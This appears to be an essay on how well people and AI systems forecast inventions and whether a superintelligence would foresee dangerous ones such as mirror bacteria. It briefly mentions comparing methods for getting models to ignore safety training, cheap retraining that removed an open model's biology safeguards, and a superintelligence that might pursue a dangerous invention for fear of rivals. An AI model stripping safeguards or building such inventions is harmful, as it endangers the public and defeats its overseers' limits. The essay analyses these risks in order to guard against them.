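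In the 1990s, several writers described the technology they expected armies to have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions from five such works, including a think-tank report and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the predictions in the fields they knew. A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had fully tested the predicted system, offered it for sale or put it into use.

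The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions about sensors, command systems and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance alone.

These forecasts were about what would be feasible by 2020. The score of 0.76 is hard to judge because Kott and Perconti did not compare it with a simple baseline, such as assuming that everything then in development would be ready in time. They also removed the writers' caveats, so that "possible by 2020 if the research succeeds" became "available by 2020", which makes it impossible to check calibration. They did not count the technologies that the writers failed to predict, so a writer who made one safe prediction and failed to predict anything else would have scored 1. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since a weapon that nobody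 predicted can be a catastrophic surprise.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues found much lower success rates than Kott and Perconti did. Only 14 percent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 percent of those with shorter horizons. Much of the difference from Kott and Perconti probably comes from the scoring, because Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the time horizon from the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeded only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would count an invention that arrived in 2010 as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they were testing timing. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best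 at predicting when.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. But about 80 percent of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Albright suggests that these forecasts did better because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

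### Materials that nobody had tested

Computers can also make forecasts from old scientific papers. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. Their program processed 3.3 million abstracts and gave each word a list of 200 numbers, adjusted so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. If two words have the lists $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, a standard measure of their similarity is

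$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers ranked materials by how similar their names were to the word "thermoelectric". Some materials ranked high even though no abstract had mentioned them together with that word.

To test the method, the researchers reran it using only abstracts from before a given year and tracked the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, scientists were eight times as likely to study one of these within five years as a randomly chosen unstudied material, and three times as likely when the comparison left out materials whose electronic structure made them poor candidates. One of the best thermoelectrics known in 2019, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have ranked in the top five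 four years before anyone reported it in 2012.

Tests on past discoveries often suffer from leakage, which happens when a system's training data contains the answers. Leakage was unlikely here because the program was trained only on the old abstracts. The bigger weakness is that the main test counted any material that scientists later studied, whether or not it worked well.

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 percent by adding information about which scientists had worked on which topics, and so who was in a position to make a given connection. Such methods therefore partly predict where people will look. A superintelligence would have an advantage in this part of forecasting its own discoveries, since it decides where to look.

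In *IdeaTaste*, a newer study, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write research proposals themselves, using the literature of four fields up to 2025. They compared over 90,000 of these proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The comparison of concrete approaches is close to a test of design forecasts. Leakage cannot explain the models' poor results, because seeing the 2026 papers in advance would have helped them. However, a proposal that nobody carried out in 2026 may still have been a good idea.

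### Which idea will work?

Choosing between two given ideas is easier than coming up with the right one. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested the easier task on AI research. Each question described two methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

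Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than that, even when they could search for related papers. Wen and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it the same search tool. The trained model got 77 percent of 1,585 new comparisons right. On a smaller set about language processing, it got 64.4 percent right and human experts got 48.9 percent.

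To limit leakage, the main test used only papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Wen and colleagues also tried the system on unpublished projects, where it got 63.6 percent. That drop could mean that some answers had leaked into the main test, or that unpublished ideas are harder to judge. Published papers nearly always report that their own method won, so a model can do well on them partly by recognising which idea is the new one.

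*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models trained for the task could match or beat much larger general ones. Its comparisons came from public leaderboards, which may have been in the larger models' training data, but if so, this did not help them much.

Experience with similar experiments seems to improve forecasts more than a better model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, tested whether models could rank proposed changes to an AI system by how much each would help. It used records of over 2,600 AI experiments that took more than 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Rankings were scored by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match with the real ranking and about 0 for a random one. Giving a model lessons from earlier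 experiments of the same kind raised its score by 0.27. If its ranking had been random before, that gain would raise the share of pairs in the right order from 50 to about 59 percent.

That gain made automated research more productive. When models could choose only a fixed number of experiments, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger with these lessons than without them. Lessons from other kinds of experiment increased it by 11.6 percent. Adding such lessons could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. This supports Benthall's view that better data can matter more to a forecaster than better thinking, at least for today's models. Leakage is less of a concern here because it would have raised the scores both with and without the lessons.

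The surest way to prevent leakage is to use results that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test that uses 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. But unpublished results are hard to collect, and 21 are too few for a precise score. If each question were yes or no, a model that guessed at random would get 15 or more right about one time in 25.

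### Judging a research proposal

Choosing a line of research usually means judging proposals before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as the researchers did.

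The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes a November 2026 rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If twenty models guessed at random, the best would be expected to score about 60 percent. So the results don't show that any model can judge these proposals, and the score below chance may be bad luck. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* was also posted, objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable used little reasoning and could not search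 the web.

Leakage is unlikely, since the proposals and scores were new. But TASTE does not measure whether anyone can foresee a discovery, because nobody has carried out the proposals. The researchers could all be wrong about which are promising, and a model with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing with them. The task was hard even for the researchers, whose estimated agreement was only 53 percent before any discussion and before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases.

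AI systems do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half as much computing, a multiplier of 2.3, though the 95 percent range ran from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn has not released the tasks, to keep them out of future training data.

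A model can do well on TasteVal by choosing useful next steps, like the game player in Sotala's comparison, even if it can't predict at the start what it will find. Current systems may therefore be better at guiding research than at predicting its results.

### Can models predict themselves?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models about their own future behaviour, which none of the tests above did. They trained each model to answer questions about what it would do in an imagined situation, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, then compared the two models' predictions of what the first would do.

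Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 percent of the time, even after training on Llama's past answers. So Llama seems to have had some information about itself that those answers did not reveal. But the method failed on more complex tasks, and an invention is far more complex than a choice between two options.

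A system's forecasts of whether it will succeed at a task are more relevant to inventing. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested such forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) by having models estimate their chance of solving each programming problem before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the problems they went on to solve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which problems they would solve, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

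Some of the overconfidence may be easy to correct. If a system predicts success with 90 percent confidence but succeeds only 60 percent of the time, anyone who knows its record can lower its estimates. Correction is harder if the system is just as confident on the tasks it fails as on the ones it completes. Tests on public problems can also mislead, because a model may have seen the solutions in training. Its confidence may then reflect memory, which it won't have for a machine that nobody has invented.

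### Forecasting world events

Researchers know much more about how well AI systems predict elections, prices and wars. These predictions are closest to effects forecasts, because the outcomes often depend on how many people react to events.

Many early claims that AI could match the best human forecasters were based on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises against trusting these claims, because several of the studies had problems with answers leaking to the AI. Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

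The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41 percent of the time. This is compatible with equal skill but does not prove it.

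The comparison also depends on superforecasts from 2024. People and AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems were being compared with outdated human results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasting for autumn 2026.

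Another objection concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The systems receive the current market price, which already summarises what many people think. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench would have scored better by repeating that price. None reliably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than knowing when to repeat the market price.

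The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and live professional forecasters, so its comparison does not depend on old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the best bots against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
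| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to show that either side was better. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public contest late that August. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

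These results make it likely that the best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as very good human forecasters. But most of the evidence concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest horizons. An invention's effects may take decades to appear, and nobody has tested AI forecasts over such a long period.

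### How well did people forecast AI?

AI is a recent test of how well people forecast timing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

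Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that AI systems reached on three benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. Experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. However, the forecasters overestimated progress in making clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

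Extending a trend worked better in at least one case. On ForecastBench, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) had 0.101. In October 2025 the institute extended this improvement in a straight line and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. It reported likely parity in July 2026, about four months before the central date and well within the range. Like the forecasts that Farmer and Lafond tested, this one did not require knowing how the improvements would be made.

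But AI progress has also broken a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than someone extending the trend would have expected. At the old rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

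It can be hard to tell whether a trend has really changed, because the answer can depend on what is measured. Sherburn found that the computing multiplier of the best models on TasteVal had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When he measured the quality of the final results from the same experiments instead, he found a steady doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

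### When experts assume that something is impossible

Some of the most surprising discoveries of 2026 were things that specialists had assumed nobody could do. In the 3SUM problem, a program receives $n$ whole numbers and has to find out whether any three of them add up to zero:

$$a_i + a_j + a_k = 0$$

Checking every group of three takes about $n^3$ steps. A better method takes about $n^2$ steps. It sorts the numbers and then, for each one, searches the list from both ends for two others that cancel it. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve the problem in about $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. A similar hypothesis concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps, and specialists assumed that no method could lower the exponent.

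These hypotheses were forecasts of what could not be done. Researchers showed that, if they were true, many other problems could not have faster algorithms either. Earlier in 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues used the 3SUM hypothesis in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* to argue that one step of their own method probably could not be much faster.

That October, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of Kirkpatrick's co-authors, helped publish the refutation. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms discovered by Claude that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. For a million numbers, the 3SUM algorithm would save only about 1 percent of the steps, even ignoring the new method's overheads. But the hypothesis was that no such improvement existed, however small.

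The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing these hypotheses about two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, though he admitted that this was not mathematical evidence. He wished for a theorem like the one behind his belief that P ≠ NP, which shows that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for a huge range of others. By November, AI systems had refuted both hypotheses and a third that he believed, about the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Counting the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, he scored himself "1-for-4".

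If Gasarch had given each of the four a 90 percent chance of being true, his Brier score would have been 0.61, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50 percent. But four cases that AI happened to settle in one month are not a fair sample. Refuting the 3SUM hypothesis required only one faster algorithm, whereas proving it would have required ruling out every possible one, which nobody knows how to do. False hypotheses of this kind are therefore more likely to be settled than true ones.

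Specialists were also less surprised in private than their published assumptions suggest. Vassilevska Williams had believed since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and she and a student had tried to refute them. Claude's proof used their approach with a different mathematical structure. When she later gave the student's notes and the relevant older papers to two publicly available Claude models, both refuted those conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, neither succeeded in three attempts. By then she knew which papers to give them, so this was not a fair test of foresight. But it suggests that a researcher's own view of what is possible may be more accurate than the field's standard assumptions.

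About six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. Using a similar approach, they refuted the corresponding hypotheses for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers that add up to zero. Knowing that 3SUM had a faster algorithm presumably encouraged them to look for another. A convincing forecast that something is feasible might encourage researchers in the same way, so a system could help others build a dangerous device by announcing that it is possible.

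A failed search is evidence only about searches of similar quality. Decades of human effort gave good reason to expect that people would not find a faster 3SUM algorithm soon, but much less reason to expect that a new kind of searcher would fail. A superintelligence could also wrongly infer from its own failed searches that its successors would fail. A more capable successor might find a weapon design that the superintelligence had sought for years without success.

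### From today's systems to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would probably do better than current models on most of these tests. The tests are still little evidence of how well it could forecast its own inventions, partly because most of them involve something that a person has already described. Wen and colleagues gave their system two ideas to compare, and ForecastBench supplies the questions. A system trying to forecast its own inventions would first have to think of the right question. *IdeaTaste* comes closest to testing this, and current models did poorly on it.

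The tests also mostly reward correct answers about likely events. To measure how often forecasters miss rare but important inventions, researchers would need a list of inventions that nobody predicted, along with the forecasts people made beforehand. In 2018, Kott and Perconti recommended studying such omissions.

Greater intelligence may also help less with self-prediction than with predicting other things. A more capable system would be better at forecasting, but it would also attempt harder inventions, which would be harder to predict. The mixed results of Barkan and colleagues fit this possibility, but they tested only a few generations of models on programming tasks. A more informative test would be to have each new AI system make sealed forecasts of its research for the coming year and see whether its successors forecast more accurately.

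## Would it foresee a dangerous invention in time?

Failing to foresee a dangerous invention can be much worse than failing to foresee a better battery, because some inventions might do irreparable harm the first time anyone uses them. A system that doesn't foresee the battery loses little, since it can still use the battery once it has invented it.

### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back after drawing it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

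Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they first change how the world governs itself. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group that plans something terrible, and no institution can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states. A few people would also destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

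To illustrate a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If Szilard had discovered this in the 1930s, he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. In reality, a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. But physicists learned this only by doing the research, so they could not have relied on it beforehand.

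A black ball could cause disaster without a malicious user. A technology might give governments an advantage if they strike first, or give millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up. It might also have a hidden risk that destroys its inventors by accident. A system would have to get the science right to foresee any of these, and for the first two it would also have to predict how people would behave.

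### Dangerous knowledge next to useful knowledge

Nielsen applies this idea to superintelligence. People will want a system that finds out how nature works, because such knowledge brings enormous benefits. But he argues that such a system will "inevitably uncover closely-adjacent dangerous truths". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

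Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. Learning to control something usually makes it possible to use that control for good or harm, so the same research can help doctors make a treatment safer and help someone else make a disease worse. Nielsen admits that this is only a rule of thumb. It doesn't fit nuclear weapons well, because they depend on a chain reaction that either sustains itself or doesn't.

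Much depends on the gap between understanding a danger and being able to cause it. Physicists had the main theory of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, but the first atomic bomb came in 1945, after the discoveries of the neutron and fission and a project that cost more than $20 billion in today's money. A system that learned quantum mechanics could have stopped at several points before the bomb. If the gap were very small, it would have no such opportunity.

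### The reply from foresight

One reply to Nielsen is that people have often seen such dangers early. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone knew that uranium splits, and biologists have warned about mirror-image bacteria that nobody has built. A superintelligence should be at least as good at this. If its developers trained it to avoid technologies that human institutions can't handle, it could recognise the dangerous ones and not pursue them.

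Mirror-image bacteria are the more instructive example. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it or break it down, so it could cause fatal infections and spread almost unchecked.

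Researchers were enthusiastic about mirror life in 2019, and agencies in China and Germany funded work on it. By 2024, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, many of those researchers had changed their minds. That December, 38 scientists from ten countries published a warning in *Science*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

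None of these scientists had a working design for a mirror bacterium. They needed only to forecast its effects. This helps the reply a lot, because the strongest arguments against foreseeing inventions apply to designs. The forecast could also be rough, since a system can decide not to build something without knowing how many people it would kill.

A cautious system can also tolerate many false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its possible inventions is dangerous, and that it flags 99 percent of the dangerous ones but also 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million possible inventions, 100 would be dangerous. The system would avoid 99 of those and make one by mistake, and it would give up 9,999 harmless inventions, or 1 percent of them. That would be an excellent result unless a single dangerous invention could end civilization.

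### The dangers missing from the list

The example assumes that someone knows the warnings catch 99 percent of dangers. A list of foreseen dangers can't supply that number. If people had foreseen five dangers, the list would contain the same five cases whether they had missed one other danger or five hundred. Estimating how good people are at foresight also requires counting the dangers they missed.

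Nielsen names asbestos, the pesticide DDT, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons as inventions that were meant to help but did great harm. Leaded petrol was not a failure of foresight, because doctors warned about it in the 1920s and companies sold it anyway. A system that acted on such warnings would have avoided it. Chlorofluorocarbons are better evidence against the reply, because nobody worked out for more than forty years that they would damage the ozone layer.

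The worst omissions would be missing because nobody would have survived to record them. An easy way to destroy the world could exist without anybody or anything having stumbled on it yet, because chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, as Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. An inventor guided by theory can go straight to arrangements that chance would almost never produce, and a superintelligence would get there much faster.

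He also imagines a planet whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and could not suspect their danger. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. But once lit, magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make some oxygen and a strong spark might burn the whole surface. A superintelligence there could perhaps work this out from theory, but it would be safe only if it did so before the experiment, and it would have no special reason to learn the chemistry first.

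The two successes are also less clear than they look. No one has confirmed the forecast about mirror bacteria, because no such bacteria exist. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biologist John Glass says that none of the scientists who wrote the warning could think of an adequate countermeasure. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, expects that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well. If he is right, the warning was a false alarm, though it may still have been sensible to issue it.

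The warning also depended on somebody deciding to look. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces part of the story to a member of a charitable funder's biosecurity group, who suggested investigating the risks. A system could do this routinely by assigning some of its copies to look for harm in everything the others propose. Those copies would still find only the harms they had the concepts to recognise.

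Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction, but his foresight did not prevent the bomb. He first urged colleagues to keep their results secret. Then, fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and their letter helped start the American project. A superintelligence that foresaw a dangerous invention might likewise pursue it for fear that a rival would.

### Castle Bravo

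In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had calculated that it would release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, with a range from 4 to 8 million, but it released 15 million. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) quotes one of the designers as saying "We Didn't Know What the Hell We Were Doing". Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that scientists had not realised how much the fuel would contribute.

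The designers were leading experts and had the complete design. Even so, Castle Bravo is weaker evidence against the reply than it first seems. Everybody involved knew that the bomb was extremely dangerous, and a system instructed to avoid dangerous technologies would not have built even a 6-megaton one. The designers misjudged only how large the danger was. Such a mistake matters most when a system goes ahead because it has calculated that a risk is acceptably small.

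The stated range is the more worrying part. If it had been a 95 percent range on a bell curve, a result of 15 would have been almost nine standard deviations too high, which should never happen in practice. The range covered the uncertainty within the designers' theory but not the chance that the theory left something out. A better estimate of any risk includes both:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid S)\,P(S) + P(H \mid F)\,P(F)$$

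Suppose a system calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 percent when the analysis is flawed, the total risk is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from possible flaws, so more precise arithmetic would hardly reduce it. Independent analyses would help, but only if they did not share a mistaken assumption.

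Physicists had faced a much larger risk during the war. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists got the later calculation wrong and not this one. Luck may not be the whole explanation, because an error by a factor of 2.5 ruins an estimate of a bomb's power but doesn't overturn a safety argument with a tenfold margin. A system with doubtful theories should therefore prefer experiments whose safety doesn't depend on an exact number.

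### Acting on a weak forecast

A system that doesn't trust its forecasts can move in small steps and check the result of each. Fermi's team did this with the first reactor. They built it layer by layer and measured the neutrons as they went, so they could tell when the reaction was about to sustain itself. They also had control rods to stop it.

Small steps help much less when nothing measurable warns of danger. If each organism in a population leaves $r$ copies of itself on average, the population multiplies by $r^n$ over $n$ generations. Over 50 generations, it shrinks to half a percent of its original size if $r$ is 0.9 and grows 117-fold if $r$ is 1.1. A researcher making slight improvements to a harmless organism could raise $r$ from 0.9 to 1.1 in a single step, and might not notice until the organism had spread. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford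 and colleagues (2026) argue that there would be few reliable warning signs of mirror life, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

Reversing a step can be difficult too. A laboratory can destroy a sample but can't make people forget a published result. Results that are fairly harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, so checking each step by itself isn't enough. A careful system is also slower, which could let less careful rivals get ahead.

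Testing in isolation has a different weakness, because the safe distance may depend on the forecast that the test is supposed to check. The Americans held the Bravo test far from any large population, but they had planned for a much smaller explosion. The Nuclear Museum reports that radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles. It contaminated people on nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that had gone unnoticed inside the security zone. A safer plan would have allowed for the largest explosion that well-tested physics permitted, but it would have required a much larger evacuation.

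An isolated test can also mislead even when it is done perfectly. In a sealed laboratory, chlorofluorocarbons are safe, stable gases. They cause harm high in the atmosphere, after years of use by millions of people, and no laboratory contains those conditions. Isolated testing is most useful for harms that appear quickly and on a small scale.

The remaining option is to stop at a threshold until more is known. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that biologists in the 1970s called for a pause in recombinant-DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. At a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, they agreed that the work should continue under strict guidelines. They had stopped before they knew whether the danger was real, and they lost little because the pause was short.

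Deciding where to stop on the way to mirror life is harder. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop at which participants saw great benefits and few risks in individual mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting medicines. Stopping too early would sacrifice those benefits. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested that a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might be a red line. Others asked how difficult the remaining steps would be. If they were easy, stopping there would leave little margin. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who gave up work on mirror life, opposes waiting for clear evidence of harm. "If we wait for this, it will already be too late," she says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

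A pause is most valuable if people use the time. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, which researchers have proposed before any mirror life exists. A pause can also be very dangerous. Bostrom imagines that the wartime physicists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. With about 2.3 billion people alive, going ahead would have meant 23 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. He thinks they might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

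A threshold works only if everyone who could cross it respects it. If ten groups could each build a dangerous device, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60 percent. Almost everyone agrees that mirror life is a bad idea, but Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

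Nielsen answers the reply similarly, arguing that even if one superintelligence avoids dangerous research, armies and other groups will want systems without such restrictions. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to give far more help with dangerous biology. A superintelligence might still foresee the dangers, but one system's foresight could give only limited protection. A system far ahead of all others could protect people better, though they would then depend heavily on its judgement.

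### What can wait for a later system

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that humanity can leave some of its problems, but not all of them, to a safe superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to arrive late in a period of rapid AI progress, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. But highly destructive technologies might come before any AI system that could manage them. Some solutions, such as negotiating a treaty, also take years however much help is available.

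People can reasonably leave much of the problem of dangerous inventions to later AI systems if AI learns to foresee such inventions before it learns to make them. Otherwise, those later systems may arrive after the damage is done. The evidence so far is not reassuring, since current systems seem better at guiding research than at predicting its results, although the tests did not cover harm.

Deciding that a problem can wait also requires forecasting when it will arrive, and physicists in the 1930s were bad at such forecasts. If nanotechnology came early, postponing preparations would look like a serious mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse do recommend that at least a few people become experts in nanotechnology now, but their reason is that it could affect other problems.

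The time for acting on a warning could also be very short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the history of the last century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would then have followed the discovery of fission by about 200 days. Szilard, who had the idea of a chain reaction before fission was discovered, would have had about six months' notice instead of five years. A superintelligence might think fast enough to use those months well, but governments would still need time to meet, debate and reach agreement.

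MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a clear sign that such rapid progress has begun, for example AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, a series of modest advances might never convince people that something serious was happening. They also discuss ways to slow the fastest period of progress, including mandatory tests before companies release new systems. Neither measure requires anyone to name the dangerous invention in advance, which is an advantage because they expect that nobody has yet imagined many of the most important developments.
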